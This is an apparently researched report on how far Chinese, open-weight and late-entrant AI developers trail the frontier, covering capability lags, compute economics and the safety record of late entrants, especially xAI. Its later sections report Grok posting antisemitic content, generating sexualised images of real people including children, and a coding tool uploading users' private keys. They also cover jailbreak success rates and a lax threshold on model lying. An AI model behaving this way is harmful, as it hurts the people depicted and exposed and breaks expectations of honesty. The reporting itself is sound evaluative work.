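Chinese models, open or closed, have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The maximum fits the time Chinese labs took to roughly match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 came within two points of it in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The minimum fits DeepSeek's R1, which came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The average lag is longer for Chinese models than for open-weight models partly because the open-weight figure includes Meta's Llama models, which were ahead of Chinese models until 2024.

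### One developer at a time

The same arithmetic applies to single companies. This table assumes a steady frontier rate of 15 ECI points a year and covers the period up to February 2026. A company can be ahead of the trend line if its model scores above the line for that date.

| Developer | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
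| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 month (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months (January 2025) | 11.9 months (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 months (July 2025) | 10.0 months (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 months (July 2024) | 17.8 months (February 2026) |
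| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

Each company's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a new model, then drops that day. Anthropic had both its shortest and its longest lag in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even OpenAI was nearly six months behind the line just before it previewed o1. So a six-month lag on a given day is weak evidence that a company is in trouble, because it may be about to release its next model. Meta's 19.5-month lag is stronger evidence, because no leader in the table ever had a lag close to that long.

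xAI's smallest lag came with Grok 4. Its largest is probably inflated, because Epoch AI dates Grok 3 from 9 April 2025, when outside programmers could first use it in their own software, although xAI had launched it on 17 February. Using the launch date would cut the maximum to just under ten months.

The trend line can also overstate a lag. Llama 3.1 405B was only one to two months behind the nearest matching models in July 2024, but the table puts Meta five months behind because the straight trend line ran about five points above the best real model that summer.

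Horizontal lags have the opposite problem. Frontier models arrive one at a time, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, from 5 August 2026, scores 155.16. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.07 the previous December and GPT-5.3 Codex passed 156 in February, so Muse Spark 1.2 was about six months behind. If it had scored a tenth of a point less, its lag would have been nearly eight months. The problem was worse in the early years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. A follower could gain on GPT-4 in points throughout that year while its lag in months kept growing.

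Epoch AI also refits the index as new results come in, which changes the scores of old models. Grok 4 was 0.16 points above OpenAI's o3 in the May data and 0.15 points below it in the September data. By the later scores, Grok 4 was 2.8 months behind the frontier at release, although it had just taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Grok 4.20's lag at release rose from a few weeks to three months. The score of Muse Spark, Meta's comeback model, fell from 155.1 to 152.6, which raised its lag at release from two months to 4.6.

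### Two indexes that disagree

People who track open-weight models disagree about whether the lag has narrowed or widened since DeepSeek released V3 and then R1 around New Year 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index and reports that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with V3, then narrowed to between two and three and a half months by 2026. On a collection of 17 separate benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around R1 and has grown since.

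DeepSeek released V3 and R1 only 25 days apart, but V3 was an ordinary language model, while R1 was a reasoning model at a time when hardly anyone else had one. In the table above, DeepSeek's lag goes from its largest in December, with V3, to its smallest in January, with R1. A curve that averages over a few months will mostly reflect R1, so V3's larger lag is easier to see in a chart that plots each release separately.

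V3's 9.8-month lag is also suspect. It comes from matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The ECI puts V3 more than six points above Opus and only 3.4 months behind the frontier. The two indexes probably differ because yaroslavvb used the current version of the Artificial Analysis index for every date. Its tests suit 2026 models, so older models score close together near the bottom and their order is partly noise. yaroslavvb measures the lag from the earliest leading model with an equal or higher score, so a single old model with a lucky score can add months. yaroslavvb warns about this noise and left out an open model, Solar Mini, that the index ranked implausibly high.

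The indexes also disagree about recent models, but in the opposite direction. The Artificial Analysis lags for the first three models below come from yaroslavvb, and the others use the rankings at release. The ECI lags use the horizontal method with Epoch AI's September data.

| Model | Released | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
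| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 3.4 months | 5.9 months |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 2.1 months | 6.2 months |

For every 2026 model in the table, the ECI lag is longer, by two and a half to more than six months. Uncertainty in the ECI doesn't explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro would still be 5.2 months behind if its score were at the top of its 90% range. The indexes also sometimes rank the leaders differently. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI but only tied with Claude Fable 5.1 according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

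Other evidence fits the longer lags better. In the month Grok 4.6 appeared, Musk told Cursor's staff that his AI unit had fallen behind, and a Meta employee said much the same about Meta. A plausible explanation for the difference is that followers prepare for the tests used in the most-watched rankings, while the ECI draws on a wider mix of tests, including some that are hard to prepare for. But nobody has broken down the two indexes by test to check this.

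If the ECI is roughly right, the companies with the most chips had no visible advantage over the Chinese labs in the summer of 2026. SpaceX's Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 were both about six months behind the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 4.9, and DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro 6.2. The ranges for these scores overlap too heavily to rank the models, but the scores make it unlikely that SpaceX or Meta was far ahead of Moonshot. SpaceX and Meta had both once come closer to the frontier than the Chinese labs usually did, so the comparison might look different a few months earlier or later.

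### Tests the developers can't see

The 17-benchmark collection allows a more direct check on training for the test, because eight of its benchmarks keep their questions private. Each benchmark is divided by score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and a lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. This produced about 110 usable lags. By the spring of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

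Training on leaked questions would produce this pattern, and so would milder practices, such as repeatedly adjusting a model until its score on a well-known benchmark rises. Real work probably resembles the private tests more than the public ones, so a customer may find followers further behind than the usual rankings suggest. Amazon found this when it ran Ergo on its private coding test.

Some of the difference may be spurious. People who run private tests often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret from the developers. Those companies sometimes run the models badly, which lowers the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped a closed model cross a threshold early. Both effects would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long, but they would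 have to be very large to account for four months.

Lags on particular skills mostly fall between the public and private figures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for hacking by October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for.

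None of these measurements covers the leaders' unreleased models, so the true lags are probably longer. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public results exist for it. For instance, Epoch's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and without a score.

### When a gap has to shrink

Because a percentage score can't go above 100, two developers who both keep improving must end up with nearly equal scores, however much more one of them spends. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute rises. For a measure with no upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. METR's time horizon has no upper limit and grows much faster than that.

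The gap between two developers' models can shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose a task is a chain of independent steps, and the leader's model fails at 2% of steps while the follower's fails at 4%. Half the time, the leader's model can finish a chain of about 34 steps, while the follower's can finish about 17. If both developers halve their error rates, the difference in success per step falls from two percentage points to one, but the chains grow to about 69 and 34 steps, so the difference in length doubles. A customer who checks the work after every step would say the follower is catching up, while one who wants to hand over a whole project would say it is falling further behind.

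The ECI has no ceiling because its fitting process undoes the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores, so gaps between models don't have to shrink as the models improve. In Epoch AI's two measurements, the open-weight gap went from 7 points to 8.

A follower's lag in months can grow even while its gap in points shrinks. In the model that Fogelson and colleagues use, the follower's effective compute grows more slowly than the leader's. Suppose both start from the same point, and the leader's grows 30-fold a year while the follower's grows tenfold. The follower then needs about 1.5 years to get where the leader was after one year, and almost three years to get where the leader was after two, so its lag doubles from just under six months to more than eleven. The lag grows this way on every measure, including percentage scores that are converging, because in the model the same compute produces the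 same score whoever uses it.

The followers in this model never raise their spending, so their compute grows only because chips and methods improve for everybody. That describes a university or a small start-up better than SpaceX or Meta. An entrant that started with less compute but increased it as fast as the leaders did would stay the same number of months behind.

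## What compute buys, and what it does not

Developers get very different results from the same amount of compute, and the size of those differences determines how far a late entrant can get by spending money. A rich company could catch up by buying compute if capability depended on compute alone, but it would waste most of its money if capability depended mainly on methods the leaders keep secret.

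### The "secret sauce" regression

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two. They took 809 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + residual

The left side, called the log-odds, stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Compute is six operations per parameter per training token. The period term measures progress that all developers shared. The company term, the "secret sauce", measures how much better a developer does than a small developer with the same compute. The residual covers the remaining differences between models from the same company.

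β came out at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. The differences between companies were larger. The most efficient got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Models from the same company also varied a lot, with a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

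Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, and company effects explain 14 to 18%. Much of the rest is specific to individual models. These proportions are different at the frontier. The table breaks down the gain from the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (which scored 30.2%), to the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%).

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
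|---|---|
| About 5,000 times more compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effects | +0.3 |
| Effects peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

The extra compute accounts for more than all of the gain. This is the basis for the paper's main claim, that 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier comes from compute.

Compute can dominate at the frontier, even though efficiency varies widely below it, because compute varies even more. By the paper's β, a 61-fold advantage in efficiency adds about 1.4 to the log-odds, half as much as a 5,000-fold advantage in compute. The leaders also learn each other's best methods fairly quickly, so a developer that wants to beat them usually has to scale up as well. A developer aiming for a fixed, lower score can substitute better methods for compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell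 50-fold during the sample period, with shared progress and company methods contributing about equally. Small models also take little enough compute to retrain many times, and they can learn from a larger "teacher" model, a technique the paper counts as "secret sauce".

The 80 to 90% figure is probably too high. For the largest closed models, the paper relies on compute estimates from an outside website, which put GPT-4.5's training at about 4 × 10^27 operations. But Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in that period. At the prices and chip speeds they assume for Chinese companies, that would buy at most about 4 × 10^26 operations. If the website's estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the gain.

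The choice of sample matters more. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 61 largest models from major developers, β fell to 0.47 and the period term rose. By the paper's formula, shared progress was then equivalent to about 50 times as much compute, instead of 7.5 times. With this β and the lower figure for GPT-4.5, compute would explain only about half of the gain at the frontier. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, and β would shift if the compute figures changed. But these large models are the ones that matter to a company trying to reach the frontier.

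### Why Anthropic credits algorithms

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He said this was why most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed under 10^26 operations. 机器之心 reports that he also suggested a developer with no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

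His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic couldn't see other developers' figures but believed its own training was more efficient than theirs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also confirmed that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, had estimated that the original Opus 4 run used 3 × 10^26 operations, but he revised that down sharply in a reply to backslashN.

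Kaplan and the regression can both be right, because they mostly describe different models. The regression's sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5, the regression's best model, scores 137, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with a weaker pretraining result, scores 149. When Mertens and colleagues added the reasoning models back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

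The share of progress attributed to an input also depends on how much developers increased it. Compute at the frontier grew enormously between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, so the regression attributes most of the progress to compute. Anthropic's scores rose through 2026 while most of its runs stayed under 10^26 operations, so much of that gain must have come from something other than larger runs, though a tenfold larger run might still have helped as much as it would have before.

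Sometimes the gains from compute and from better algorithms can't be cleanly separated. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A late entrant with a big cluster would therefore gain more from such a method than a lab with a smaller one that copied it on the same day.

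The regression also counts only the compute used to train each model, while Kaplan is talking about compute for AI research more broadly. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for that research, and Anthropic's bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter shows that a developer can have a large budget even if its final training runs are modest.

They do disagree about the future. Mertens and colleagues thought frontier progress might slow significantly if compute growth did. Anthropic's 2026 models are evidence against that, at least for the compute in a single run. But "most" may leave out the strongest Claude models, and Anthropic published no figures for individual models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

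Many companies could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but few know how to produce a frontier model with one. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumptions, the run would take about 55,000 H100s for three months and cost roughly $260 million, with a plausible range of $120 million to $560 million. xAI had several times that many chips when it released Grok 4.

### What a follower can skip

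Denain and Wu's ratios give a rough idea of how much a follower could save by skipping the leaders' failed experiments. Suppose a model's final training run costs $500 million.

| Company whose ratio applies | Final runs' share of R&D compute spending | Total R&D compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 9.6% | $5.2 billion |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 12.3% | $4.1 billion |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | 22.6% | $2.2 billion |

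At MiniMax's ratio, the follower saves $3 billion. But MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which makes up about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs. Denain and Wu's estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, roughly the same as Z.ai's. The 12% figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its spending total leaves out hardware it owns.

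Even exact shares would be hard to interpret. A company might have a high share because it copied the leaders' methods, because it couldn't afford many experiments, or because it happened to release an expensive model that year. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai has overtaken the leaders. To do so, a follower would eventually need discoveries of its own, and its share might then be closer to OpenAI's.

### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

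The final run also needs less compute each year to reach the same capability, though nobody knows exactly how much less. MIRI estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It grouped models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis index and, for each of about a dozen score levels, tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach that level. The rates for individual levels range from 2 times a year to about 30,000. The median is 16, and an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels is 57, which MIRI rounds to 60 in the paper's title.

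Excluding Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 from the analysis left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44. One critic had objected that these two models accounted for the result, because their developers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for weak methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The critic withdrew the objection after the analysis was rerun.

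Other objections have held up better. Developers have become better at training for benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time, so newer models look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use, which the estimate ignores. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix and found efficiency gains ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered it unreliable and preferred a different method, which gave about sixfold.

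MIRI's author and the critic made similar predictions of how much compute a developer would need by September 2026 to match a particular DeepSeek model from a year earlier. The author's prediction implied a 20-fold fall and the critic's about 13-fold. The author expected the compute needed to fall about 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. The critic also agreed that an older figure of threefold a year, based on pretraining alone, was too low for catching up. About tenfold a year seems a reasonable working figure.

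If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a $500 million final training run costs $50 million a year later. At MiniMax's ratio of total spending to final-run cost, the whole effort would then cost about $220 million, compared with OpenAI's $5.2 billion, but it would only match last year's capability. The saving shrinks as the follower catches up. A follower six months behind needs about a third of the leader's training compute, and one a month behind needs more than four fifths. This would help explain why xAI approached the frontier quickly and then couldn't stay there.

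Grok 3 shows that an entrant with enough compute can match a leader's model without matching its compute efficiency. About a week after Grok 3 launched, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score level with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, based on estimates. xAI could do this in early 2025 because it had a very large cluster and used it on one model. This is hard to repeat when the leaders have equally large clusters and better methods.

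### Building time and money

Turning money into compute takes time, and larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
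| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

xAI's first Memphis cluster, which took 122 days, shows that a determined company can beat these times. Power may be harder to rush, since the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Machines for making advanced chips take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

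Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of the leaders' compute, partly because cautious investors would want to see the returns from one project before funding another ten times larger. At the time, OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The slowdown hasn't shown up yet. According to Josh You's more recent figures, OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

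If the delays do become a constraint, they should slow the leaders first. A leader that wants to go from $30 billion of compute to $300 billion may need new chip factories, while a follower going from $3 billion to $30 billion needs only data centres and power. The follower would still wait two or three years, and at current rates the leaders' spending would grow at least ninefold in the first two.

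A one-gigawatt campus costs around $45 billion, including the chips. SpaceX seems to have paid less per gigawatt. It added about 0.7 gigawatts between the end of 2024 and March 2026, while its AI business spent about $20 billion on capital investments, or $29 billion per gigawatt. Neither figure is precise, because companies don't always pay for capacity in the same period they finish it.

Renting avoids the construction delay if somebody has capacity to spare. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, before prices rose in 2026. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. At $45 billion a gigawatt, a newcomer would need well over $200 billion to own as much as either company.

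Even a much better method wouldn't get a small company around this barrier for long. Once others could see that it worked, as happened with reasoning models, the leaders could run it on their existing clusters, while the inventor would need a year or two to build one.

### Who could still enter

There is no overall shortage of chips outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, or just under a quarter. The share could be from 20 to 30%, depending on how long new chips wait for installation.

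Under the same assumptions as before, a final run of 10^26 operations and all the research behind it, at OpenAI's ratio, would occupy about 150,000 H100s for a year, which is under 1% of the world's operating AI compute. This would cost about $2.7 billion, or $1.2 billion at MiniMax's ratio. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, two start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, had each raised about $2 billion by mid-2025. That would pay for roughly one attempt, provided the company already knew how to get as capable a model from 10^26 operations as Anthropic does.

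Few potential entrants could pay for repeated attempts. Microsoft and Amazon have the money and the data centres, though Epoch AI says it doesn't know how much compute their own frontier teams use. Cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave have chips, but they rent them to AI developers, and neither company is known for building frontier models. A wealthy government could pay for a cluster and hire a team, though the Gulf states have so far found it easier to invest in the existing leaders. China's largest technology companies have the staff and the income but limited access to American chips. Apart from SpaceX and Meta, which are already competing, probably fewer than ten companies could enter and then keep paying.

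The spare compute may not last either. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. OpenAI plans for more than ten gigawatts in 2027. Compute on that scale would require AI investment, already near $1 trillion a year, to keep growing, so the leaders may well fall short. But if an entrant waits until 2029, rivals may have reserved most of the chips it wants to rent.

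### AI researchers as a barrier

The leaders increasingly use their own models to do research, which might eventually shut newcomers out. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. According to IT之家, McCandlish also expects AI-led research on algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much.

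If AI made a leader's researchers four times as productive, Greenblatt's formula implies that the leader's software progress would be 2.1 times as fast, close to METR's main estimate. By the same formula, a follower with the same staff and no AI help would need 5.4 times as much R&D compute to keep up.

But followers also have AI help, because the leaders sell it to them, as Anthropic did to xAI's engineers. Suppose public models make a follower's researchers three times as productive, while better in-house models make a leader's researchers four times as productive. The leader would then progress only 17% faster, gaining about two months over the follower in a year. Public models might even be more valuable to a company that struggles to hire than to a leader, since they partly replace the researchers it lacks.

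The size of this barrier therefore depends on how far the leaders' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch index in November 2026, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. If a point means about the same on both versions of the index, the gap is five to six months of progress at the public frontier's long-run rate, and less at Anthropic's recent pace.

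It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024, with later posts) points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, in which case a late entrant could eventually get it too.

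If Tadepalli is right that much of the speed-up came from extra R&D compute, the prospects are better for a rich entrant, which can buy compute too, and worse for a company with a small budget, since a model that proposes ten times as many experiments is of little use without the chips to run them.

AI-assisted research has probably made late entry somewhat harder so far, though by less than the doubling at Anthropic might suggest. Late entry would quickly become harder if the leaders stopped selling their best models.

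## What is known of late entrants' safety practice

In the summer of 2026 Meta and SpaceXAI were both about six months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Both had enormous data centres and owners willing to pay for them. Yet a panel of outside reviewers scored Meta's safety practice about twice as highly as xAI's, so catching up through heavy spending doesn't seem to determine how a company handles risk.

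### The AI Safety Index

The scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release and whether employees can safely report problems. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in six domains, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators. The overall score is the average of the domain scores on the American grade scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

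| Company | Score | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade for current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F | No |
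| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | F | F | No |

The Index grades disclosure as well as conduct. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The four companies that didn't answer the survey rank lowest. Careless companies may be less inclined to answer, but not answering probably lowers a company's grade too, since answering the survey is one of the indicators. xAI answered earlier surveys, so its failure to answer this one may explain part of its fall from D to F.

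Failure to respond can't explain most of the gap, though. Z.ai responded and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which didn't. If we drop the whole information-sharing domain and approximate the scores from the published letter grades, xAI's score falls from 0.65 to about 0.6 and the ranking of the nine companies stays the same. xAI also got an F for current harms, a domain that relies heavily on outside benchmarks and reported incidents.

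The Index may also be biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its fears. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is a policy opinion and not a safety practice. Such bias would probably lower every company's grade more than it would change their order. Mistral objected that the Index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. That objection has some merit for Mistral and DeepSeek, but it doesn't apply to xAI, which runs its main models on its own servers.

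DeepSeek got its F largely because the reviewers had little to grade. It has published no safety framework, and they found almost no evidence of tests for dangerous capabilities. Its models also did badly on the safety benchmarks. Chinese law requires security assessments before a public launch, so DeepSeek presumably does some testing that foreigners never see. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the catastrophic risks that Western companies' frameworks address.

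### What xAI has published

xAI has published more than DeepSeek has. In the version of its safety framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models into saying things they don't believe. The limit on lying is extremely lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

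The biology section is more serious. xAI worked with SecureBio, RAND and others to identify the steps towards a biological weapon where a model could help most, and it runs filters to detect those topics in conversations. For cyberattacks, it relied on Grok's general training to refuse criminal requests, reasoning that Grok was still worse at hacking than a human professional.

The Index reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because they found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release, and no body with clear authority to make that decision. The label is slightly harsh, since xAI does describe the two limits as conditions for deployment, but limits do little if nobody is responsible for enforcing them.

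xAI's model cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a model, have often arrived late. When xAI launched Grok 4 without one, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's long record of warning about AI. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted that the company hadn't explained how it built the model either. xAI said it had run internal tests, and six weeks later it published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

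| Model | Public release | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes pre-release testing largely similar to what the company had done for Grok 4. If so, xAI had tested Grok 4 but failed to publish a card for it, though outsiders could not have known about the testing in July 2025. The two-month delay before xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is less certain than the other delays, because the February release may have been a trial version.

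### Incidents and allegations

On 8 July 2025, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok's account on X posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. Testing the new configuration on a few hundred posts would probably have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

A worse scandal followed around the start of 2026, when X users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, from ordinary photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and xAI restricted the image tools. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (22 January 2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after tests of the mobile app, the website and the X account. It criticised the age checks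 in particular. Apple's app store listed the app as suitable for ages 13 and up.

In February 2026, former employees gave The Verge anonymous accounts of how xAI handled safety. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness* quotes one who called safety a "dead org at xAI" and another who said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The second also alleged that Musk wanted a more unhinged model because he equates safety with censorship. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that Musk attributed the departures to a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", which doesn't address the safety allegations. xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers and runs safety evaluations throughout development.

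The claim that xAI had no working safety team is believable, although "zero safety" can't be literally true of a company that had published test results three months earlier. The Index reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but their finding is only partly independent support because the institute's evidence included press reports.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a related claim from a lawsuit. The engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. These are one side's allegations, which a court would have to test. The December framework allows employees to report breaches anonymously and promises protection from retaliation. If Kim's account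 is accurate, staff have good reason to doubt that promise.

The company was also careless with its coding tool, Grok Build, which Willison says could upload the entire directory in which a user ran it. One user who ran it in a home directory reported that it uploaded private keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos. The company disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete everything it had collected.

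The Grok incidents are evidence of whether xAI tests its models before releasing them, and that habit matters for severe risks too. Some people who worry about human extinction think the incidents matter little, because they believe catastrophic risk depends mainly on how capable a model is. They think the alarming fact is that xAI builds frontier models at all, not that Grok is sometimes vile. They are right that a polite model could still be very dangerous.

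### The tests of Grok 4.5 and 4.6

Both models that brought SpaceXAI back towards the frontier, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, had safety evaluations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, six days before the date on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out on release day, but the company corrected several of its safety results five days later. Both cards appeared after the Index stopped collecting evidence, so the Index gave xAI no credit for them. In this table, a jailbreak is a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards.

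| SpaceXAI's result | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Gives in on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
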